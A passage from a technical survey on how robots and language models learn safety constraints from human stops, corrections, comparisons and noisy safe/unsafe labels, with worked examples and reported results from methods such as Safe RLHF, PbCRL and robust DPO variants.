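The survey is more informative about people. In it, 100 volunteers watched nine videos, each showing 5,000 steps of a robot that hit at most one hazard. They said whether they would stop the robot and, if so, at which step. For four of the videos, Poletti and colleagues compared the answers with stop times generated by the formula, keeping α at 1 and trying γ = 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.98. In three of the four, the median human answer was close to at least one of the generated times. In the other, the second video, no value of γ matched well.

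This test is lenient because each video could match a different γ, although a supervisor's foresight should be much the same across videos. The median also hides how much the volunteers differed, which matters for a robot with only one supervisor. The volunteers reported a step instead of stopping a robot live, so their answers probably include little of the reaction delay in real stops. The survey supports the idea that people stop a robot in anticipation of danger, but it is weak evidence for the exact formula.

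### Trust and effort

Whether a supervisor steps in also depends on whether they expect the robot to recover on its own. One way to remove this guesswork is to show them each action before the robot takes it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on letting people block catastrophic actions, took this approach. Each block then applies to a specific action, and the supervisor's reaction time doesn't matter because the system waits. But if a robot chooses ten actions a second and a person needs one second to check each, an hour of operation takes ten hours to supervise.

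Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that showing each action in advance is difficult and slow with a real robot. In their model, the supervisor has to decide without seeing the next action, so they compare what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do:

$$P(\text{step in}\mid s)=\sum_{a}\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\Phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-e\Big).$$

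Here π_h is the rule the person would act by, π̂ is their mental picture of the robot's policy, and e is the effort of taking over. As before, Q is the total reward expected after an action, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose swerving is worth 10 units more than driving on, and the effort of taking over subtracts 2. A supervisor who is 90% sure that the robot will swerve by itself expects to gain 1 unit by stepping in, before subtracting the effort, and does so 16% of the time. A supervisor who is 50% sure expects to gain 5 units and almost always steps in. Although the danger is the same in both cases, a learner that treats silence as approval would learn a looser constraint from the supervisor who trusts the robot more. Trust probably grows as the robot improves, so silence late in training may be weaker evidence than silence at the start.

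Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a robot arm putting an eight-sided block through a matching hole. People were in control about 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than either a rule that always predicted "no intervention" or a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. But the designers had to choose e separately for each task, from 3 in a lunar landing game to 150 in a button-pressing task. These numbers depend on the scale of the values in each task, much as α depends on the scale of the cost. The model also assumes that people have an accurate picture of the robot. It considers only the current state, but as Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge, a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

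### Stepping in because the robot is stuck

Newer evidence suggests that people watch how the robot has been doing over a longer stretch. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three handling tasks, 24 runs in all. They trained a separate reference policy for each task to estimate how good each state and action was. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not a person stepped in, but its progress over the last k steps differed. They measured this progress as V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}), where V is the expected reward from a state onwards. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed.

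In one model, a person intervenes with one probability when recent progress is below a threshold and with another when it is above. Ranking six learning algorithms by final success gave the same order with this model as with real people. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But this match doesn't show that the model predicts when a particular person will intervene.

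The tasks involved picking up and assembling objects, so people mostly stepped in to help, not to prevent harm. This matters for constraint learning because a takeover can have either motive. If a supervisor takes over because a robot has spent a minute failing to grip a cup, a program that treats every takeover as a sign of danger will learn that gripping cups is forbidden. Separate buttons for "dangerous" and "stuck" would remove much of this confusion, at least when the supervisor has time to choose.

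The takeovers themselves were also imperfect. Measured against the reference policies, people's corrective actions were worse than their own full demonstrations, and the robot's final policy often chose a different, higher-value action. Sometimes both actions were reasonable, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. A learner can infer that the person wanted a change without assuming that their exact movement was the best or only safe one.

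### A stop doesn't show what to do instead

Even a perfectly timed stop leaves open many alternatives to the stopped action. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never land.

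Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by taking the policies that cause the fewest stops and finding the gap in true reward between the best and worst of them. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the ideal one, only the ideal policy avoids all stops, and the gap is zero. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, almost any other behavior is allowed. Their solution is to keep the learner close to an earlier policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task, changing it only enough to avoid stops.

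This difficulty is less severe in the constrained problem of the first section, where the designer supplies a separate reward for landing, so stops only need to mark what is forbidden. But the learner still has to look beyond the action that was stopped. An action that never leads to an immediate stop, such as driving too fast towards a blind corner, can lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable. Pronovost and colleagues show that a policy that avoids every stop must avoid such actions too.

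### How a correction narrows the possibilities

A push to the left contains something a stop doesn't, namely a direction. In Safe MPC Alignment, the method of Xie and colleagues, a robot uses model predictive control (MPC). It plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first action and then plans again. Each plan ξ has a task cost J(ξ) and a safety value

$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi),$$

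which is negative for safe plans. The φs are known features of the plan, such as position, and the robot has to learn their r weights θ. It chooses the plan that minimises

$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-w\ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big),$$

where w is a small positive number. The second term grows without limit as the plan approaches the safety boundary, so the robot keeps some distance from it.

When a person pushes in direction a, the robot keeps only those values of θ that satisfy two conditions:

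$$\langle a,\nabla B(\xi,\theta)\rangle\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_\theta(\xi)<0 .$$

The first condition is that a small change to the plan in the direction of the push must not make the plan worse by the person's own standard. The strength of the push doesn't matter, and for any given θ, half of all possible directions satisfy the condition, so the person doesn't have to be precise. The second condition is based on the assumption that the plan was still safe when the person intervened. Each condition divides the set of possible weights along a straight boundary.

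The second condition makes the method sensitive to delay. If a supervisor pushes only after the plan has crossed their limit, the cut rules out the limit they had in mind. Xie and colleagues assume that people correct a robot before it becomes unsafe, and provide an emergency stop for when it is too late to correct it. That stop resets the robot but doesn't change θ.

Early corrections are less of a problem. In a pendulum simulation, Xie and colleagues varied how close to the safety boundary the corrections came. Their method found the right constraint in every setting, while a maximum-likelihood method that treated each correction as a stop near the boundary failed when corrections came well before it. However, the simulated corrections always satisfied the two conditions, so the test didn't include late or mistaken ones.

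### How many corrections are enough?

The first cut always passes through the value of θ that the robot is currently using. To remove as much as possible whichever way the person pushes, the robot uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. Xie and colleagues state that each correction then leaves at most a share 1 − 1/r of the volume. If the initial set has volume V₀ and the person would accept any θ within a ball of radius ρ, the robot must find an acceptable value within

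$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\,\rho^{\,r}/V_0\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

corrections, where τ_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. The acceptable ball survives every correct cut, so the remaining volume can't shrink below it.

For the pendulum, r is 2, the initial set is a square with sides of length 8, and ρ is 0.02. The formula gives 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues report 17.28 before rounding, apparently because they left out the factor π. In 50 simulated runs, the method needed an average of 11.8 corrections. For a simulated two-link arm with five weights, the formula gives 69, and the method needed 25 to 30.

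The guarantee is slightly too strong in two dimensions. If the remaining set is a triangle, a cut through the ellipse's centre parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area, not one half. Using 5/9 raises the pendulum's limit to 19 corrections, which hardly changes the practical conclusion. But greater precision requires more additional corrections when there are more weights. Halving ρ adds two corrections to the printed limit with two weights, about 16 with five, and 270 with 20.

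Fifteen students also taught robots in two simulated games and one task with a real arm. In the first game, a drone had to fly through a gate whose position it didn't know. In the second, an arm had to reach through a narrow slot. The real arm had to pour water into a sink while moving past it.

| Task | Successful trials | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 89.3% | 15.7 |
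| Simulated arm | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These are good results for people new to the task. But the averages leave out failed trials, and a trial in the games counted as a failure once it passed 25 corrections, so the averages understate the effort a typical user would need.

The drone also learned less about the gate than its success rate suggests. All its targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but was wrong at the bottom, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if its target is below the gate. A robot can learn a boundary from corrections only where its task takes it close to that boundary.

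### One push in the wrong direction

Suppose a robot is learning its minimum distance, which could be anything from 0 to 4 metres. The true value is 1.3. The robot tries 2 metres, and the user correctly pushes it closer, leaving 0 to 2. It then tries 1 metre, and the user presses "closer" again by mistake. Only distances from 0 to 1 metre remain, so later pushes can only move the estimate back up towards 1. Xie and colleagues test for failure by checking whether the final estimate is near the edge of the initial range, but 1 metre is far from both 0 and 4, so this test would not detect the error.

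In the drone game, one user mistakenly pressed "up" at the beginning and could not correct the drone afterwards. Xie and colleagues identify human mistakes as the main cause of failure in their studies. If each correction had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and any wrong correction made the trial fail, only 72% of trials with 16 corrections would succeed. The actual success rate was 89%, which suggests that wrong corrections were rarer or that some did not cause failure, perhaps because users accept a range of constraints.

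Xie and colleagues assume that corrections point the right way on average, but their algorithm makes a cut after each one. They suggest loosening the first condition by a small amount ε, so that a slightly wrong push no longer removes the right answer. A push in the opposite direction could still remove it unless ε were large, in which case the robot would learn less from correct pushes. They also suggest filtering out mistakes statistically before cutting. Bayesian updating with a noise model would avoid permanent cuts.

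## Can comparisons show where the limit lies?

Someone picking the safer of two runs doesn't have to react quickly or say what the robot should have done instead. But comparisons alone give only an order, so a program can rank every run correctly without locating the safety boundary.

### Order without a limit

The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into costs. If C(A) and C(B) are the total costs of two runs, the chance that a person picks A as the safer one is

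$$P(A\text{ safer than }B)=F\big(C(B)-C(A)\big),\qquad F(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

When two runs have equal costs, the person picks each one half the time. They pick the run with the lower cost 73% of the time when the costs differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 99.3% when they differ by 5.

Suppose a person prefers a robot's pass at 2 metres to one at 1.5 metres 73% of the time, and the pass at 1.5 metres to one at 1 metre 88% of the time. The costs of the three passes could be −2, −1 and 1. Costs of −4, −3 and −1 would fit equally well, because the formula uses only the differences between costs. If a positive cost means "unsafe", the pass at 1 metre is unsafe under the first set of costs and safe under the second, and further comparisons cannot show which set is right, however many are collected.

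Even the differences in cost depend on who is comparing. They are measured relative to how inconsistently the person answers, so a consistent observer produces larger differences than a hesitant one for the same passes. If someone always picks the wider pass, the answers determine only the order of the costs, and the fit keeps improving as the program moves the costs further apart.

To find the zero point, the learner needs a case known to lie exactly at the limit. A designer who knew that a pass at 1.3 metres was only just acceptable could give it a cost of zero and have people compare other passes with it. Usually nobody knows such a case, because the limit is what the learner is meant to find. Safe/unsafe labels can also set the zero point if the program treats each one as a comparison with an imagined run of cost 0. The chance that run A gets the label "unsafe" is then F(C(A)).

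This assumes that people judge a run against a standard in their heads as reliably as they compare two runs side by side. POLAR's higher noise setting for ratings suggests that ratings are less reliable than comparisons.

### An imagined answer at the limit

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined the two kinds of feedback for language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the other judgements train a cost model. If people consider answer y₁ more harmful than answer y₂, training the cost model minimises

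$$-\ln F\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\ln F\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\ln F\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),$$

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term separates the two answers, and the others compare each of them with an imagined answer of cost 0. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost at or below zero. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset with human judgements of both kinds, which researchers now often use to test other methods.

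The comparisons can outweigh the labels. In a small example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a very safe answer has a cost fixed at −0.9, and a second answer is also safe but slightly worse. People compare K answers in all possible pairs, so there are (K − 1)/2 comparisons for every label. The "safe" label pushes the second answer's cost C₂ down, while the comparisons with the better answer push it up. The two forces balance where

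$$F(C_2)=\frac{K-1}{2}\;F\big(-(C_2+0.9)\big).$$

With three answers, C₂ is −0.45, on the correct side of zero. With five, it is about 0.12, so the model classes a safe answer as unsafe even though every judgement was right. The example depends on fixing the better answer's cost at −0.9. If training could lower that cost freely, it could satisfy both the comparisons and the labels, so the problem is most likely when something keeps costs small, such as a penalty on large values.

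Negative costs can also offset the positive cost of an unsafe answer. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets its constraint despite the unsafe answer. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". A zero budget would prevent this if costs couldn't be negative, but training on comparisons rewards the program for giving safe answers a range of negative costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will satisfy the constraint.

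### The missing tail

Li and colleagues argue that a comparison model can rank and label every run correctly and still let a robot exceed its budget. They attribute this to the model learning costs that are more symmetric than the true ones, which have a long upper tail. A robot that hits one obstacle is often in a bad position to avoid the next, so a few runs have far higher costs than the rest.

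Suppose a robot's budget is an average cost of 20 per run. Eight runs cost 10 each and two cost 100 each, so the average is 28 and the robot is over budget. A comparison model might give each of the eight safe runs a cost of −1 and each of the two unsafe runs a cost of 2. Every run is on the correct side of zero, but the learned average is −0.4, so the robot appears to comply.

The curve F helps explain why the learned costs don't reflect how bad the worst runs are. Raising an unsafe run's cost from 5 to 50 increases the probability of its label from 99.3% to practically 100%. This hardly improves the fit, so training does little to give a disastrous run a proportionately high cost.

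Li and colleagues call their solution preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL). For runs labelled unsafe, it replaces the usual loss −ln F(C) with

$$-\ln F(C-\delta),\qquad \delta>0 .$$

The interval from 0 to δ is the "dead zone". The loss for an unsafe run now becomes small only when the run's cost is well above δ. With δ = 1, training pushes an unsafe run's cost of 0.5 up by 0.62 per unit of learning rate, compared with 0.38 under the usual loss. Safe runs keep their old loss, −ln F(−C). The probabilities in the two losses then add up to less than one, so the dead zone is a training device and the losses no longer form a noise model.

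Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone makes an unsafe run's cost higher at every later training step. They conclude that it gives the learned distribution a heavier upper tail. But the proof would also hold if every unsafe run's cost rose by the same amount, which wouldn't distinguish a disastrous run from a slightly unsafe one. The proof also considers only the safety loss, not the comparisons.

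### Opposite errors on the same task

In the Goal task, a simulated robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. It is allowed an average of up to 20 collisions per run. Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF, which labels every step of an unsafe segment as unsafe, and with a plain comparison model based on Safe RLHF. They also tested these methods on Push, where the robot has to move a box too, and Button, where some obstacles move.

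| Method | Goal: true cost (budget 20) | Goal: reward | Push: true cost (budget 35) | Button: true cost (budget 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs known | 20.7 | 23.5 | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| Plain comparison model | 27.0 | 24.3 | 41.9 | 50.8 |
| RLSF | 8.2 | 5.8 | 20.1 | 4.3 |
| PbCRL | 18.5 | 23.4 | 34.9 | 37.5 |

Of the two older methods, the plain model underestimates cost and RLSF overestimates it. On Goal, the plain model's learned cost settled at 0.12, just above its limit of zero, while the true cost was 35% over budget. RLSF's learned cost was about 90 when the true cost was 8.2, and the robot lost three quarters of its reward.

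A script generated all the labels from the true costs, so none of these errors came from a labeller. They also barely affect accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, so a designer who checked only how often the model agreed with the labels would have missed them. On Button, the plain model sorted 82% of runs correctly into safe and unsafe, and PbCRL sorted 80%, yet only the plain model's policy went more than 10 units over budget.

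The clearest evidence for the dead zone comes from changing δ within PbCRL. On Goal, the true cost was 28.1 with δ = 0, 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. The dead zone made the robot safer on this task, but setting δ to 0.1 made almost no difference. PbCRL therefore starts with a fixed δ and adjusts it during policy training until the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. Labelling errors can therefore affect δ. For example, the lax labeller's false alarms make rare violations look more common than they are, which would push δ up and make the constraint too strict.

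It is less certain that PbCRL works because it recovers the tail of the cost distribution. Li and colleagues measured how far each learned cost distribution was from the true one, using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. On Goal, Push and Button, the methods with smaller distances also ended closer to the budget. But in a driving task with a blocked road, the distances were nearly equal, 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the plain model, yet only the plain model went over budget. PbCRL may stay within budget largely because it pushes unsafe runs further from the limit.

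Li and colleagues used human labels only in a preliminary test on a small language model. An AI judge assessing harmlessness preferred the model's answers after PbCRL training to its answers before it in 82.1% of comparisons. The figure for Safe RLHF was 76.5%. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure.

### Saying how much worse

People can also tell the learner directly that some violations are much worse than others. Papadimitriou and Brown illustrate the need for this with three paths across a grid. One path is good, another crosses a bad square, and the third crosses a slightly worse one. Even a complete list of comparisons shows only that the first path beats the second and the second beats the third. It doesn't show that the gap between the good path and the bad ones is larger than the gap between the two bad ones.

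In their method, a person sorts demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how the gaps between the groups compare. The program then assumes that a demonstration i from a better group k beats a demonstration j from a worse group ℓ with probability

$$F\big(\beta(\bar r_i-\bar r_j)-m_{k\ell}\big).$$

Here r̄ is a demonstration's average reward per step, including penalties for breaking constraints, and β sets how reliable the rankings are. The margin m_{kℓ} works much like the dead zone. The better demonstration's r̄ must be higher by more than m_{kℓ}/β for the ranking to be likely under the model, so a larger margin produces a larger difference in penalties. The program adjusts the margins until the learned gaps have the proportions the person described.

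The program estimates which features of the situation are constraints and how large their penalties are. It starts with a random guess. At each step it picks one feature and either switches its constraint on or off, or slightly changes its penalty. It keeps any change that makes the rankings at least as likely. If a change makes them less likely, the program keeps it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and the program reports the most probable combination it finds. Each step only re-scores existing demonstrations, which takes much less computation than training a new policy for every possible constraint.

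In one test, a simulated point had to reach a corner while avoiding two regions with true penalties of 10 and 100. Papadimitriou and Brown report that across their experiments the method inferred constraints of different severity more accurately than earlier methods. But it inferred severity partly from the margins, so a person who misjudged them would teach it the wrong penalties.

The method avoids the problem of the missing zero point by assuming that the task reward is known and that a step that breaks no constraint has no penalty. It can therefore learn which features are forbidden and how bad they are, but it doesn't estimate a cost budget.

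Grouping also saves labour, since sorting 30 demonstrations into three groups of ten takes a person only 30 decisions and yields 300 comparisons between groups. But putting one demonstration in the wrong group affects about 20 comparisons together. The likelihood treats the comparisons as independent, so the posterior will be more confident than 30 decisions justify.

### What wrong comparisons do to the costs

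Li and colleagues also tested PbCRL with some simulated preference labels wrong, although they say the method assumes error-free feedback. The table gives the distance (smaller is better) between the learned and true cost distributions on Goal.

| Share of wrong labels | PbCRL | Plain comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

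PbCRL with 10% wrong labels was still closer to the truth than the plain model with no wrong labels, but at 30% its advantage was gone. In the blocked-road task, the two methods were similarly close to the truth at every noise level. Li and colleagues report only distances from the truth for this test, not the true costs of the resulting policies, so we don't know at what noise level the robot would have exceeded its budget.

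A simple calculation shows why flipped comparisons are especially harmful to the upper tail. If a share ε of choices is recorded the wrong way round, the chance that the record favours the run with the lower cost is

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,F(\Delta),$$

where Δ is the true difference in cost. A learner that ignores the flips will choose whatever difference reproduces this probability. With ε = 10%, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.78, while a true difference of 5 becomes 2.1. With ε = 30%, no difference can appear larger than 0.85. The flips compress large differences much more than small ones, so the worst runs move closest to the rest.

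Errors in safe/unsafe labels can also shift the zero point, and better comparisons would not correct the shift. The lax labeller calls a run exactly at the limit "unsafe" only 36% of the time, so a model fitted to the labels as given assigns that run a cost of −0.58 instead of 0.

### Undoing a known share of flips

If the designer knows ε, the program can remove the average effect of the flips. Let Δ now be the amount by which the rejected option's cost exceeds the chosen option's. The ordinary loss is ℓ(Δ) = −ln F(Δ), and the aim is a corrected loss ℓ̃ that equals it on average once flips are taken into account. A correct record occurs with probability 1 − ε and a reversed one with probability ε, so the corrected loss must satisfy

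$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-\Delta)=\ell(\Delta),\qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(-\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(\Delta)=\ell(-\Delta).$$

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, and then subtracting, gives

$$\tilde\ell(\Delta)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) apply this correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward or cost model. They prove an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of comparisons that are wrong, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. As with wrong labels, a 30% error rate therefore multiplies the data needed for the same bound by about six.

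Another option is to include the flips in the noise model. If p is the probability the learner gives to the recorded choice, the loss becomes −ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]. This adds a floor to the Bradley–Terry model, much as a lapse rate adds one to the response curve for labels. Both approaches lead to the right costs with unlimited data and the right ε, but they treat individual comparisons very differently. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for how strongly each comparison affects the model during training. For ε = 10%, the formulas give these weights.

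| Probability the learner gave the recorded choice | No correction | Corrected loss | Flips in the noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.07 |

A record to which the learner assigns almost no probability is probably a flip. The noise model gives it almost no weight, while the corrected loss gives it even more weight than the ordinary loss does and relies on other comparisons to cancel the error. But the noise model also gives almost no weight to a correct record of a hazard that the learner hasn't yet learned.

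### Tests with flipped safety preferences

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 27,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF after randomly reversing some of them. DPO only trains a model to favour the safer answer and has no cost budget, so the test measures how often the trained model's answers are unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from a small model, Pythia-2.8B, according to one automatic safety judge.

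| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| DPO with the corrected loss | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Correcting the loss for flips helps by at most about 5 percentage points. Dr.DPO, which trains against an unfavourable mixture of the comparisons, and CompassDPO do far better, but they have most of that advantage even without added flips. A second judge rated far fewer answers unsafe (19% instead of 57% for DPO without added flips), and by its ratings the corrected loss helped only at 20% and 30% added flips. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the percentages.

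The corrected loss did much better on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, where it reduced unsafe answers from 26.6% to 6.6% with no added flips. The correction may have removed human errors in the original data, but it also adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every comparison, so the model may simply have trained harder. A related method, cDPO, subtracts ε from each weight instead and did worse than plain DPO, with 37.9% unsafe answers. These results fit harder training at least as well as they fit the removal of human errors.

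CompassDPO doesn't require a value for ε. After the first 30% of training, it partly reverses the few comparisons that conflict most strongly with what the model has learned, and it limits the influence of those with the largest losses. This works well when errors are random, because most of what the model has learned by then is right. If most labellers overlook a particular hazard, however, the conflicting comparisons may come from the few people who noticed it, and CompassDPO could reverse the correct ones, a failure that tests with randomly flipped comparisons can't detect.

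In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) reversed up to 40% of the safety comparisons in the same dataset. They trained the model so that small changes to its safety-related parameters wouldn't make it much less safe. The version that held up best also used scores from an existing cost model, which other researchers had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF without the added flips. Its success under heavy noise is therefore partly due to clean information that a designer with only noisy labels wouldn't have.

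### Flips that depend on the example

People probably make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, for instance when the answers are long. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. Their program alternates between improving this estimate and training the language model. A comparison with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on the training, and above 50% the model learns the opposite of the recorded preference.

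They tested the method on general preference data, not on safety judgements alone. In one dataset, with 40% of choices flipped, Pythia-1B trained with the method picked the better answer in 71% of clean test pairs, compared with 52% with plain DPO and 48% with the loss corrected for a single flip rate. The single-rate correction did badly because the flips weren't random. A program generated them from features of the answers, and always flipped the comparisons it rated most likely to go wrong.

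These conditions favoured the method, because the flips followed the kind of regular pattern it is designed to detect. Xu and colleagues did make the test somewhat harder by letting the learner use only the length of the answers. Their theory also leaves a gap, because they prove that training on flipped data leads to the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the estimated flip rates converge quickly if the preferences are right, but the program starts with neither.

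Consistent errors in safety labels can look like a real preference. If labellers usually choose the longer of two answers as the safer one, they may be missing hazards buried in long texts, or the longer answers may really be safer because they include warnings. The recorded choices could be identical in both cases, so a designer would need someone to read a sample of the long answers closely to find out which explanation is right.

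## What happens when the noise model is wrong?

A learner that assumes the wrong error rates can infer the wrong limit from ordinary labels. The four distance labels in the flip model example were 3.5 metres safe, 1.5 unsafe, 2.5 safe and 4.5 unsafe. When the learner assumed a 10% chance of error in either direction, 2 metres was the most probable limit, at 74%. If it instead assumes the lax labeller's rates, m = 0.30 and f = 0.02, an "unsafe" label has a probability of 0.70 at an unsafe distance and 0.02 at a safe one. The probabilities of a "safe" label are 0.30 and 0.98 respectively.

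| θ | 1.5 unsafe | 2.5 safe | 3.5 safe | 4.5 unsafe | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.6% |
| 2 m | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0134 | 21.2% |
| 3 m | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0041 | 6.5% |
| 4 m | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0013 | 2.0% |
| 5 m | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0441 | 69.7% |

The products add up to 0.0633, and 0.0441 is about 70% of that. The most probable limit has moved from 2 metres to 5.

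If the limit is 2 metres, the labeller raised one false alarm, at 4.5 metres. If it is 5 metres, the labeller missed two hazards, at 2.5 and 3.5 metres. The 2-metre limit would be more probable if both kinds of error were equally common, but this labeller often misses hazards and almost never raises a false alarm. With the false-alarm rate f fixed at 2%, the most probable limit switches from 2 metres to 5 when the miss rate m passes about 15%. Someone who had to guess m could easily choose a value above or below 15%, and the posterior would give one limit a fairly high probability in either case.

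### What labels reveal about error rates

A learner might try to estimate m and f from the labels alone. As before, let η(x) be the true share of passes at distance x that are unsafe. The learner can observe only the share that the labeller marks "unsafe", which is f + (1 − m − f)η(x).

Suppose the share of "unsafe" labels falls from 80% at very short distances to 10% across the room. The labeller could be making no errors, with the true danger falling from 80% to 10%. Or the true danger could be falling from 100% to zero, with the labeller missing 20% of dangerous cases (m = 0.20) and wrongly flagging 10% of safe ones (f = 0.10). Both explanations predict the same share of "unsafe" labels at each distance. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) makes the general point that nobody can recover both the error rates and the true probabilities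 from noisy labels without a further assumption. More data gives a better estimate of the share of "unsafe" labels at each distance, but it doesn't show how much of that share comes from real danger and how much from mistakes.

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) shows which assumptions are enough when the error rates are constant. One is that labels are right more often than not, meaning that m + f is below 1. This rules out the explanation in which "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped, because swapping turns the lax labeller's total of 0.32 into 1.68.

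The other assumption is that some behaviour is practically always unsafe and some practically always safe. In that case, f is the lowest share of "unsafe" labels for any behaviour, and 1 − m is the highest. If the assumption is false, the method counts real danger as labelling error. In the example, it would estimate f = 0.10 for a perfect labeller and assign no risk to passes across the room, although one in ten is unsafe.

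Even this depends on the error rates being the same for every case. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that the problem is much harder when they vary, because the learner has to estimate a function for each error rate instead of a single number. Without restrictions on those functions, any limit fits the labels. Suppose 40% of labels at 1.2 metres are "unsafe". A limit of 1 metre fits if safe cases at that distance are labelled "unsafe" 40% of the time, and a limit of 1.3 metres fits if unsafe cases there are labelled "safe" 60% of the time. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) also states that error rates are unidentifiable if they vary freely from case to case.

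### Growing surer of the wrong limit

If errors cluster near the boundary, a model with constant error rates can do worse than remain undecided. In the earlier example, the limit was either 1 metre or 1.3 metres, and a labeller judged 40 passes. They called 9 of 10 passes under 1 metre "unsafe", 4 of 10 between 1 and 1.3 metres, and 1 of 20 beyond that. With flat priors on m and f, the posterior probability of the 1-metre limit was 58%.

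If the true limit is 1.3 metres, this labeller misses 10% of the closest passes and 60% of the borderline ones. If further labels arrive in the same proportions, the probability of the wrong limit, 1 metre, rises to 85% after 400 labels. After 4,000 labels, the odds in favour of 1 metre are nearly five million to one.

Neither limit fits these labels well if the error rates are constant. With a limit of 1.3 metres, a single m of 35% has to cover rates of 10% and 60%. With a limit of 1 metre, a single f of 17% has to cover rates of 40% and 5%. The 1-metre limit fits slightly better, and over many labels Bayesian updating turns that small advantage into near certainty that the limit is 1 metre. A response curve would describe the labels better, but it would put the limit where the labeller says "unsafe" half the time, which is still too close to the person.

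When there are several labellers, a model that treats their errors as independent can also overestimate the accuracy of those who make the same mistakes. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) measured this in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, using 504,000 simulated data sets. Each contained the results of four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients.

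The model overestimated the share of patients that these two tests caught, by a median of 9 percentage points and by nearly 40 in the worst cases. It also underestimated how common the disease was and overestimated the false alarm rates of the other two tests. Ana's correct objections to the loose cable looked like false alarms for the same reason.

### Assuming that people are too reliable

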